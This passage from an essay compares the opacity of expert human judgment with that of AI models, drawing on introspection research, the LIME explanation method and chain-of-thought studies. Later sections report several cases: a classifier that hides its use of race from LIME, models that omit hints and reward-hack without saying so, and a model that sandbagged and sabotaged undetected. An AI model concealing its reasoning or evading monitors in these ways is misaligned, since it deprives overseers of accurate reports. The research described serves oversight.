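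The result for intelligence matters as much as the other three. Most people know roughly what ought to affect a judgment of intelligence, and the readers' judgments evidently followed it. Nisbett and Wilson expected the same of admissions officers and car mechanics, who have learned explicit rules for their decisions. They did not count this as introspection, since such people may only be repeating the rules. But the parity argument doesn't depend on how an expert comes to give an accurate report. A doctor who cites a rule she really followed has told her patient what moved her.

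Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they were bad at predicting which influences would matter. They also had to infer the influences from group averages, so they could show that position affected choices but not that any particular shopper had chosen a pair because of where it lay.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

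In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected.

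People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including the swaps they claimed in later interviews to have noticed, the total was no more than 26%. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more often than people given two or five seconds, but they still missed most of the swaps.

Some of the reasons could not have been the real ones, because they referred to features that only the rejected face had. Someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other people gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile that the woman in the photograph they were holding did not have. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations equally detailed, emotional and confident with or without a swap. In The Psychologist, Johansson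 rejected the possibility that people had noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it, saying that interviews afterwards confirmed the effect was real.

The effect, which Johansson and colleagues named choice blindness, also occurs with tastes and smells. When members of the same group secretly switched samples of jam and tea, people detected no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when the switched jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people detected no more than half.

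These experiments show that people can confabulate fluently without noticing, but not that they usually do. In a swapped trial, the person wrongly believes she chose the face in her hand, and she may honestly describe what she likes about it. She has no such false belief in an ordinary trial. Because the explanations from the two kinds of trial are similar, a listener can't tell a confabulated reason from a true one by how it sounds. To find out how many ordinary reasons are true, researchers need an independent measure of what influenced the decision.

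### The weights doctors state and the weights they use

One way to get such a measure is to have an expert judge many cases and then work out statistically how much each piece of information, or cue, affected her judgments. The usual method is linear regression. Suppose a doctor rates how likely she would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of four patients, on a scale from 0 to 100:

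| Cholesterol | Family history of heart disease | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | No | 20 |
| Higher | No | 62 |
| Lower | Yes | 24 |
| Higher | Yes | 62 |

Let *c* be 1 if the patient has higher cholesterol and *f* be 1 if the patient has a family history, with each being 0 otherwise. A researcher uses regression to find the values of *a*, *b* and *d* that minimize the sum of the squared errors in the formula *rating = a + b·c + d·f*.

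1. The average rating is 62 for patients with higher cholesterol and 22 for the others, so *b* is 40.
2. The average rating is 43 for patients with a family history and 41 for the others, so *d* is 2.
3. With these weights, the formula fits best when *a* is 21. It then gives ratings of 21, 61, 23 and 63, each within one point of the doctor's own.

Comparing averages works here because each level of cholesterol occurs equally often with and without a family history. With many cues, researchers need a computer to separate their effects. They also rescale the weights to compare cues measured in different units. On that scale, the doctor's weights are about 1.0 for cholesterol and 0.05 for family history. If she says she gave both nearly equal weight, she is wrong about her own decisions.

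In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), the psychologist Jonathan Evans and his colleagues used this method with 35 family doctors around Plymouth, England. Each doctor saw 130 imaginary patients on a computer and rated how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The screen showed 13 cues for each patient, such as cholesterol, age, smoking and whether the patient wanted treatment. Afterwards, the doctors said which way each cue had influenced them and rated its influence from 0 to 10. The table compares their answers with the regression results for five medical cues.

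| Cue | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose ratings showed this effect (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

The doctors were right about the main influence on their decisions, and usually right when they said they had ignored a cue. But they also claimed influences that the researchers could not find in their decisions. The typical doctor rated family history 7 out of 10 and cholesterol 9, but their average weights in the regression were 0.06 and 0.38. A patient who asked such a doctor to explain a decision would probably hear the most important reason along with several that had made little difference.

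A weight as small as 0.06 can easily go undetected in 130 cases, so some doctors may have used family history a little. The method could also mislead if doctors used a cue only in certain combinations. For example, a doctor who considered family history only when cholesterol was borderline would appear to give it little weight in every case. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) concluded that the mismatch was not a side effect of fitting linear formulas. She also rejected the idea that doctors know how they decide but can't put it into words.

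A later paper by Harries, Evans and Ian Dennis, *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), suggests where the mistaken reports come from. When 30 family doctors chose which information to look at, the influence they claimed for each item resembled how much they had looked at it rather than how much they had used it. A doctor who checks every patient's family history will remember checking it, but may not realise that she would have made the same decision without it.

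### Fairer tests of self-knowledge

In a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that many studies find a lack of awareness because they test awareness badly. They proposed four requirements for such tests. A test should ask only about information relevant to the decision, and should come as soon after the decision as possible. It should give people good conditions for remembering, ideally the same cues they had when deciding. Its results should not depend on things that had no effect on the decision.

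On this view, Nisbett and Wilson asked the shoppers the wrong question. A shopper might look at the stockings from left to right and switch to each new pair that seems at least as good as the last. She would tend to end up choosing a pair on the right, but she would have made each decision on quality, so "quality" would be a true answer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related criticism that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and argues that introspection can be accurate about the process without revealing its causes.

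This defends the shopper's honesty and perhaps her introspection, but doesn't help much with the parity argument. If radiologists judged scans differently depending on their place in the day's pile, a patient would want to know that, even if every radiologist truthfully said she had considered only the scan. Her explanation would leave out something that affected the result, and nobody who relied on it could find the omission by questioning her.

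The criticism applies more strongly to studies of stated weights. The stated and inferred weights could differ even if doctors know what moved them, because the regression might have described their decisions badly or a scale from 0 to 10 might be a poor way for them to express what they know.

The best evidence for accurate self-reports comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), in which Adam Morris and colleagues tried to address both problems. In five studies, people chose between options that differed in several attributes, as they would when renting a home or picking a film, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers fitted computer models to the choices to estimate how much weight each person gave each attribute. They also allowed for shortcuts, so that people who ignored most attributes and said so would be counted as accurate.

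The average correlation between stated and recovered weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies, which means the stated weights account for about a third to about three quarters of the variation in the recovered ones. Between a third and a half of the participants described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. When Morris and colleagues asked decision scientists to predict how well people would know their own weights, the predictions were too low.

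These results rule out the view that people's reasons are generally made up, but at least half the participants still got some part of their method wrong. The results also conflict with the Plymouth study less than they appear to, because a doctor's stated weights can correlate with her real ones even if she exaggerates some of them. She might correctly rank cholesterol first and dismiss the patient's occupation and personality, but exaggerate the factors in between, and so mislead a patient about how much family history affected her judgment.

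### From shoppers to professionals

Findings about how people explain their choices of stockings and faces may not apply to trained experts. Choosing between two faces is a matter of taste, and people don't need to remember or defend their choice. A radiologist has to report what she sees, and if someone handed her the wrong scan, the shape she remembered would often be missing.

But training does not guarantee accurate reports. The Plymouth doctors were professionals making a medical decision, and Evans and colleagues cite studies of rheumatologists that found similar results. The chess experts were also highly skilled, yet they believed they were searching for a better move while their eyes kept returning to the familiar one. Nisbett and Wilson discussed an earlier review of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Every study in it that compared the weight people said they gave each factor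 with the weight they actually gave it found serious discrepancies, although almost all found some agreement too.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory may explain the differences. They expected accurate reports when a profession sets rules for weighing evidence and regularly tells its members whether they are following them. Most of the Plymouth doctors either had no protocol for these prescriptions or did not follow the one they had. They also disagreed about what the policy should be, with nineteen saying that smoking made them less likely to prescribe and eleven saying it made them more likely. A doctor who works through a fixed checklist is much more likely to state her reasons correctly.

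Some professionals also give more candid reasons than the theory of confabulation predicts. Several doctors who were less willing to treat smokers said that treating a smoker's cholesterol would be wasted effort, or that they would withhold the drug until the patient changed. Some even asked why they should help someone who would not help himself, a reason they would be unlikely to invent if they were trying to sound respectable.

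Experts often know the main influence on their judgment, but they overstate lesser influences and may miss ones they would never think of, such as the order in which they saw the cases. The evidence therefore supports the claim that expert judgment is partly opaque, to a degree that varies with the task. This is a weaker premise than the parity argument sometimes assumes.

### Peters on reasons as commitments

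So far, this section has judged reasons by whether they correctly describe the past. Some defenders of opaque models judge them by whether they help people predict what a system will do. According to Peters, the philosopher John Zerilli thinks it is enough for an AI system to offer intentional explanations, which cite beliefs, aims and reasons rather than inner workings. Such explanations let people predict a system's behavior better than chance, and Zerilli asks only that they be as useful for prediction as the explanations people give. He sees no basis for thinking that a model's "reasons" would be less useful.

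Peters accepts prediction as a test but argues that people have an advantage in passing it, because giving a reason changes what they do next.

1. When a person gives a reason for a decision, she does more than describe her mind. She also commits herself to thinking and acting as someone with that reason would.
2. Other people hold her to it and criticise her if her later decisions don't fit.
3. She therefore tends to control her own conduct so that it does fit, and the stated reason becomes one of the causes of her later decisions.
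4. A reason that was false about the first decision can in this way become a good guide to later ones.
5. A program that explains an opaque model's outputs has no such influence on the model, so if its explanation is wrong, it stays wrong until a programmer corrects it.

Suppose a manager rejects a job applicant and says he lacked experience, when she was actually put off by his accent. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she may start to consider experience. Peters contrasts this with a model that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The model uses ethnicity, but because ethnicity and age are correlated in the records, the explanation program gives age as the reason. This explanation often predicts the model's output correctly, but giving it doesn't make the model start using age.

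Peters cites later choice-blindness experiments as evidence that people do adjust. In one, people who had been tricked into giving reasons for a face they had not picked tended to choose that face when they saw the same pair again. In another, people rated a political statement and then received false feedback about which side they had taken. Many did not notice, and they still held the new opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

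Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a model's, and that this undermines the claim that the two are equally opaque. He grants that models may be more accurate and even more transparent overall. People also act against their stated reasons through weakness of will. Peters knew of no study that had directly compared how well explanations of human and model decisions predict later decisions.

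Peters adds that an expert's unconscious habits may have started as conscious reasoning. A doctor may learn a diagnostic rule, apply it deliberately for years and eventually follow it without thinking. She might then forget the reasons for it, though they still shape what she does. A model finds its own patterns in data and has no comparable history of weighing reasons. But as he acknowledges, people absorb prejudices in the same way, so a habit's origin is reassuring only if someone knows what it was.

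### How far the commitment reaches

Peters's argument depends on people applying their stated reasons to new cases, but the experiments he cites show only that people stick to a particular choice. A man who says he likes dark hair and keeps choosing the same photograph may still prefer blonde women in every other pair. He may also be going by what he thinks he chose before, without feeling bound by the reason he gave. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people could confidently reject an outcome they had wanted because they had reached it by a wrong action, and that this mistaken rejection changed their later preferences. So a false belief about one's own choice can apparently shift preferences in more than one way.

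Peters also argues that people are seldom accused of inconsistency, which suggests that they generally live up to their reasons. But inconsistency is hard to see, because a patient knows only how the doctor treated him and perhaps a relative. Evans and colleagues needed a regression on 130 cases to find that many of the Plymouth doctors hardly used factors they considered important. The doctors said they took family history seriously, and they had strong professional reasons to do so. Evans and colleagues concluded that teaching doctors about a risk factor may make them more aware of it without changing what they prescribe. Their study didn't test whether stating a policy changed the doctors' later decisions, so it doesn't refute Peters, but it does suggest that stated reasons commit people only weakly when nobody is checking.

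The commitment can also leave the unreported influence in place. The manager who starts to consider experience may go on disliking the applicant's accent. Her stated reason now has some effect, so it predicts her decisions better than before, but the influence of the accent, which matters most to someone worried about discrimination, is still hidden.

The best reply to Peters is that developers could train a model to have the same kind of consistency. His contrast assumes an opaque model explained by a separate program, but developers could train a single model to produce both a decision and a reason, and penalise it whenever the two don't match. If the model refused a loan and gave low income as the reason, they could raise the income in the application and check whether approval became more likely. They could then change the applicant's postcode, which the reason did not mention, and check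 that the decision stayed the same. A model that passed many such tests on new applications would meet the condition in step 4, because its reasons would be a good guide to its later decisions. This argument does not establish whether current models give accurate reasons.

Peters anticipates part of this reply. He argues that forcing a complex model to follow a simple explanation would sacrifice the accuracy that made it worth using, and that if the explanation fully determined the output, people could use the explanation and discard the model. This is true of an explanation that settles every case, but human reasons don't do that. A doctor who says she prescribed a drug because of high cholesterol has not said how high it must be or how she would weigh it against the patient's age. A model could likewise be consistent with its stated reasons and still use finer distinctions within them.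 Developers would have to measure how much accuracy it would lose.

Even then, a doctor who gives a new reason on Monday can be guided by it on Tuesday, whereas a model that no longer learns after its release carries nothing over between cases. Its developers could store each reason and have the system consult the record before later decisions. The record would then partly serve the function that memory and concern for reputation serve in a person. Peters compares only a single person with a single AI system, and sets aside combinations of models and human reasoners.

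Whether this would be enough depends on why commitment matters. If it matters because it makes decisions predictable, a model that passes the tests is committed in the same sense as the doctor, and its developers may have better evidence of its commitment than there is of the doctor's. If it matters because the doctor has accepted an obligation and can be blamed for breaking it, training the model to be consistent is not enough.

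## How a model's opacity compares with a person's

Expert judgment is only partly opaque, so the parity argument holds only if models are no more opaque than experts. Otherwise, the difference might be a reason to trust experts and not models. The comparison is difficult because researchers can examine the inside of a model far more closely than the inside of a brain, but what they find does not look like reasons.

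### Complete records without reasons

A neural network turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic. Its weights are numbers that stay fixed after training, and its activations are the intermediate results for a particular input. Anyone with a copy of the network can save all these numbers, change one and run the same input again to see what difference it makes.

Researchers can't inspect or test a radiologist as thoroughly as they can a model. Brain scanners record only a coarse summary of what her neurons are doing, and if a researcher shows her the same mammogram twice with one detail changed, she may remember it. The Plymouth study had only 130 decisions from each doctor, too few to detect small influences. With a model, the researchers could have tested a million patient cases, or the same case twice with a different family history.

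But someone can have a complete record of a network's numbers without knowing what they mean. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures. Suppose one of its decisive internal features is the value of one pixel raised to the seventh power, divided by the cube of a second pixel's value, and multiplied by a third and by the cube root of a fourth. An engineer could calculate this feature exactly for any picture and still have no idea what it has to do with dogs. The formula is invented, but real networks contain huge numbers of activations that nobody can interpret.

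Access to a model's internals also varies. A hospital that uses a company's model over the internet may see only inputs and outputs, so the model can be as opaque to the hospital as a doctor's brain, even though the company could examine every number inside it.

### How LIME explains a prediction

Researchers have developed post hoc methods that explain a model's decisions without interpreting its internal numbers. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced one of the best known, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in 2016. It works on any model because it relies only on how the output changes when the input changes.

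1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as patches of an image or words in a document.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with some of the parts hidden at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Count the copies that are most like the original more heavily than the others.
5. Fit a simple formula to the outputs, usually one that adds up a weight for each visible part.
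6. Present the parts with the largest weights as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula *g* that minimises

Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where *f(z)* is the model's output for an altered copy *z*, *g(z)* is the formula's output for the same copy, *π(z)* is larger for copies closer to the original, and *Ω(g)* is a penalty for using many parts. This closely resembles what the Plymouth researchers did with the doctors, except that LIME fits a new formula for each decision.

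The formula can misdescribe the model even when LIME works as intended. Suppose a model scores chest X-rays for pneumonia and gives a high score only when the image has both a shadow on the lung and a metal marker that one hospital places in the corner. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that LIME uses only four copies and weights them equally.

| Shadow | Marker | Model's score | Score from LIME's formula |
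|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The average score is 0.5 when the shadow is visible and 0.1 when it isn't, so the shadow gets a weight of 0.4. The marker gets the same weight, and the best-fitting formula is *score = −0.1 + 0.4·shadow + 0.4·marker*. A doctor who read this explanation would learn that the marker matters, which is useful, but she would also wrongly conclude that a shadow raises the score by 0.4 on its own. The shadow makes no difference without the marker, so the model would miss every case at a hospital that doesn't use markers.

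LIME can also err because it tests the model on inputs unlike any it will meet in practice, such as an X-ray with grey squares over parts of the lung. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built a classifier that used only race to decide whether real defendants were high-risk, but switched to an irrelevant feature whenever the input looked like one of LIME's altered copies. LIME then listed the irrelevant feature as the main reason for the decision. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that the approximate version of SHAP, a related method, relies on random samples, so it can rank different features as important when run twice on the same decision.

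An explanation can also mislead when it is entirely true. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. It does not tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. The bank can choose the least embarrassing of many correct explanations, whereas the manager who rejected an applicant for his accent and cited his inexperience at least risked a colleague noticing.

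Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply to such criticisms with a parity argument of their own. They argue that human experts' explanations often fail to match the process behind their judgments, yet people confidently rely on them. In their view, an explanation should be judged by whether it helps its users. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions with the help of a model that highlighted the influential parts of each X-ray. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the model alone. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

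The evidence they review is mixed, however. Other researchers found that uninformative explanations could produce as much self-reported trust as real ones, and that some methods generated reassuring pictures for untrained networks. A hospital can measure whether explanations help its own radiologists catch errors. If they do, they are worth having, but their usefulness doesn't show that they explain why the model reached its output.

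### What models write about themselves

Large language models can answer questions about how they reached a result. In 2025, Anthropic compared one such answer from its model Claude with the model's activations. When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of activations estimated the total while another computed the last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. When researchers asked how it had done the sum, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school.

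Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found another unfamiliar method in three mid-sized models. The models represented numbers as points on a spiral and added them by something like turning a clock hand through one angle and then another.

Claude's explanation resembles those Nisbett and Wilson collected from shoppers. It was a plausible account of how someone would get 95, but not of how Claude had. This is not surprising, because a model learns to add by practising on sums and learns to describe addition from texts in which people describe their own methods, and ordinary training does not check that the two match. The schoolbook method does prove that 95 is correct, though, so Claude's explanation was still a good reason to believe the answer.

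A chain of thought, the text a model writes as its reasoning before it answers, has a better chance of being accurate. The model can use what it has already written, so the text may help produce the answer. Researchers test the accuracy of a chain of thought by adding something to a question that changes the model's answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but only one of 426 explanations for these biased answers mentioned the pattern.

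Later models, trained to reason in text, do better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic put hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where flawed scoring rewarded certain wrong answers. It learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings it mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2% of its chains of thought.

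These figures measure omissions, and a chain of thought that leaves out a hint can still describe real steps. A model also has more need to write down its reasoning when a problem is hard. People might not score higher. None of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers mentioned the position of the stockings, although a position on a table is easier to overlook than a sentence in the question.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) found more accurate self-reports in models. Adam Morris had also led the study of how well people know their own weights. The researchers assigned random weights to the attributes in decisions such as which flat to buy, then trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on example choices that followed those weights but never stated them. When the researchers asked the models how much each attribute had mattered, the correlation between stated and actual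 weights was about 0.5. It rose to about 0.75 after they trained the models on examples of accurate reports, and the improvement carried over to decisions outside that training.

Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from general knowledge, whereas Nisbett and Bellows's outsiders could often guess what would influence a reader. The results are also some evidence that developers can train a model to give accurate reasons. The trained models' figure is within the range that Morris and colleagues found for people, although the tasks differed. But each decision involved only a few named attributes, and a model that reads scans has no such list to report on.

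### The part of a model that it can report

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues investigated which of its activations a language model can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they averaged over a thousand texts to calculate which pattern of activations tends to make the model write that word, either immediately or later. They then looked for these patterns in the model's activations on new texts. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

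They first tested whether the patterns control what the model reports. When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, the pattern for "soccer" appeared just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". They also split the activations for various concepts into the part made up of word patterns and the remainder. The word patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in activations between concepts. But when they swapped this part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

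The model also uses the same patterns in reasoning that it never writes down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The pattern for "spider" appeared although the word was in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

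Other processing bypasses these patterns. When a model continues a passage with lines of even width, it has to track how many characters it has written. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers among the word patterns during this task, and when they replaced any patterns for numbers in the forties with patterns for numbers in the sixties, the line breaks did not move. When they asked the model for the length of a line, number patterns appeared and it answered 46. The same replacement then changed its answer to 65. Anthropic's summary of the research lists fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts among the things the model can do without the reportable patterns.

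This looks much like the human case. A doctor can report some steps of her reasoning, but much of her perception and habit operates without her knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues drew the comparison with the human mind deliberately, and it helps the parity argument by suggesting that models and people are opaque in roughly similar ways. However, the 6–7% figure is a share of variance, which measures the size of a signal rather than its importance, and the method finds only concepts that correspond to single entries in the model's vocabulary. The figure is therefore not the share of a model's reasoning that it can report.

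The experiment also shows that researchers can test what influences a model's decision more directly than what influences a person's. Gurnee and colleagues could replace a single concept during a single decision and see whether the answer changed, whereas researchers studying a doctor have to infer from many decisions whether her stated reason influenced her.

### When a new version is harder to read

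A new version of a model can produce less informative written reasoning than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder for a person or another program to detect what Astra is doing by reading its chain of thought. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

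OpenAI describes the decline in Astra's monitorability as "substantial" in its system card, the technical document released with the model, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its own chain of thought, up from 16.1% for Sol. Like a person who can choose which reasons to give, a model that can adjust its written reasoning on request provides weaker evidence of what produced its answer.

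Part of the concern is about Astra's looped architecture, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before the model writes anything. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until models did all their reasoning in a form people cannot read. They did not necessarily think the architecture had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

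Astra also had a better record than Sol in some respects. OpenAI found it less likely to break safety and security restrictions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. A reliabilist could therefore trust Astra more than Sol, while an explanationist might trust it less. But the better record comes partly from monitoring, so it becomes less certain if monitors miss more misbehaviour. A result about one model's chain of thought also may not hold for its successor. People do not change in this way from one year to the next, so evidence from 1977 about how they explain their choices still applies.

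### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

People can sometimes learn a skill from a model that can't describe it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. It chooses moves by searching through possible continuations and evaluating positions with a neural network, but it can't discuss its choices.

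Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players might not have. They searched its activations for patterns that distinguished the continuations it preferred from those it rejected. They discarded patterns that did not seem new compared with human games, and kept only those that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and apply to new positions.

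Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions chosen to illustrate these ideas. They studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, along with some of its calculations, and then tried a new set based on the same ideas. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. The study had only four players, few positions and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from getting used to the program's style.

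The chick sexers' skill could be written on a sheet of paper, but the grandmasters learned from examples, as chess players usually do. Schut and colleagues found those examples in a new way. They needed to record the program's activations on thousands of positions, and nobody could have searched a grandmaster's brain like this for ideas she was unable to state. The study shows that an opaque skill need not stay opaque, but extracting it took a research team and produced a set of general ideas, not an explanation of any particular move. The grandmasters could also check a suggested move by analysing what would happen next, whereas a doctor who learned a new sign of cancer from a model would have to wait for biopsies to check it.

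### Which explanation would be equal treatment

A model's inner workings can be more accessible than a person's, and its stated reasons are about as open to doubt. Zerilli and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to say what someone who wants equal treatment should ask of models. Dennett distinguished intentional explanations from physical explanations, which cite physics and chemistry, and design-level explanations, which cite how a system's parts are meant to work.

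People explain one another's decisions almost entirely at the intentional level. In Zerilli and colleagues' example, Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving to buy a home. Nobody asks for an account of her neurons, which would be harder to follow and less useful. Judges and officials give the same kind of reasons, and as far as Zerilli and colleagues know, no one has ever required a human decision-maker to provide anything like a design-level explanation. They conclude that models' decisions should come with intentional explanations too.

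For a model, such an explanation might give the main factors and how much each counted, or what would have changed the outcome. Zerilli and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that tells a customer he would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of his driving had been at night. He can understand this, dispute it and act on it, and a diagram of the network would not help him do so.

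Günther and Kasirzadeh give two arguments for asking more of machines than of people. The first uses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people in 2018. A faulty sensor sent a false reading of the aircraft's angle, and the plane's software responded by pushing the nose down. The intentional explanation is that the system "believed" the plane was pointing too far up and "decided" to correct it. This is accurate in a sense, but it would fit many different designs equally well, and it doesn't show an engineer what to repair. The design-level explanation is that the software depended on a single sensor, which failed.

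Günther and Kasirzadeh consider the objection that human behavior sometimes needs a design-level explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, the disorder explains the swearing better than any belief or desire. They reply that such explanations are often unavailable for people, because nobody knows in enough detail how the brain's wiring produces beliefs, whereas engineers can usually examine an algorithm's design. Engineers can also change the design, which makes them more responsible for what the algorithm does than anyone is for another person's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore treat the stricter standard for algorithms as a default, which could be relaxed if it kept valuable opaque models out of use.

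They justify this with a relevant difference, so it is not a double standard in the usual critical sense, although they call it one. The Boeing example, however, supports their argument less than they need. Engineers had written the software's rules themselves, so investigators could trace the fault to a particular choice. With a trained network, the available design may consist of its architecture, training data and millions of weights, none of which shows which part failed.

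Sometimes researchers can find such a fault in a trained model. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) traces many of language models' addition errors to the way they write numbers from left to right while checking only one digit ahead. In 147 + 254, the first digit depends on whether the tens column carries. The tens add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do, and the model doesn't check as far ahead as the units. The explanation predicts which sums the model will get wrong. A model's own account of carrying the 1 would not reveal the problem.

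Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns models that work properly but have internal features people have no words for, like the imaginary dog recogniser. On Dennett's view, attributing a belief to a system makes sense only if it helps predict what the system will do. If no belief that people can state helps with this, the system has no intentional explanation. LIME could still produce one that sounds right, but nobody could compare it with the system's real reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a model a proper black box and conclude that only design-level explanations of it are possible.

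Research since 2021 makes this category look less sharply defined. Gurnee and colleagues tested an intentional explanation against the model's own workings when they replaced "spider" with "ant" and the model's answer changed accordingly. Günther and Kasirzadeh thought such a test was impossible for a proper black box. But the character count that guided the line breaks was not among the reportable patterns, so one model can apparently have real intentional explanations for some outputs and none for others. Where it has none, a design-level explanation may not help, since describing the network's layers will not explain to a patient or a doctor why a particular scan looked suspicious.

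Much of the dispute comes from assuming different audiences for an explanation. Zerilli and colleagues consider someone affected by a decision, who wants to understand and perhaps challenge it. Günther and Kasirzadeh consider investigators who want to prevent the next crash. Accident investigators look beyond a pilot's reasons to tiredness, training and cockpit layout, so even with people, an intentional explanation is often not enough after a disaster. Equal treatment could mean intentional explanations for the people affected and design-level ones for investigators, with more detail expected about machines because more is available.

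In *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making* (2022), Hendrik Kempt, Jan-Christoph Heilinger and Saskia Nagel argue that the explanation people should expect from a medical AI depends on what is normal for comparable decisions. Doctors rely on rules of thumb and work with limited time and information, so it would be unfair to measure a model against an ideal diagnosis in which every step is explicit. Kempt and colleagues would instead ask whether the system can be certified and whether doctors can interpret its outputs.

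By this standard, a model that flags mammograms for a second look would need less explanation than one that replaces the radiologist's full reading. The standard's weakness is that it judges models against current practice. The Plymouth doctors exaggerated how much they used family history. A model whose explanations were equally inaccurate would be no worse than normal practice, but that is a poor argument for accepting it.

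### Justifying the output instead

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to search for a model's reasons. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish motivating reasons, which led someone to a decision, from normative reasons, which make the decision right. They argue that an effective explanation needs motivating reasons, which post hoc methods cannot supply, while an effective justification needs only normative ones. They conclude that people can trust a model nobody can explain, as long as it is justifiable.

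Chess shows the appeal of this view, since a proof that a move forces checkmate is all the justification the move needs. Justification can also help where a description of the mechanism would not. An argument that compares the treatments' effects on speech and survival might help the patient who wants to keep her voice, but a list of the scan's most influential pixels would not.

In medicine, though, a justification is seldom a proof. Suppose a hospital adds a second program that writes the best case it can for whatever an opaque model recommends. It will also defend wrong recommendations, and a busy doctor may find those arguments just as convincing. A doctor who could judge every argument perfectly would hardly need the model, and one who couldn't judge them at all would have only its track record as a reason to trust it. The second program is most useful between these extremes, when checking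 an argument is easier than thinking of it. A hospital could find out how often doctors can do this by giving them justifications for correct and incorrect recommendations and counting how many of the incorrect ones they reject.

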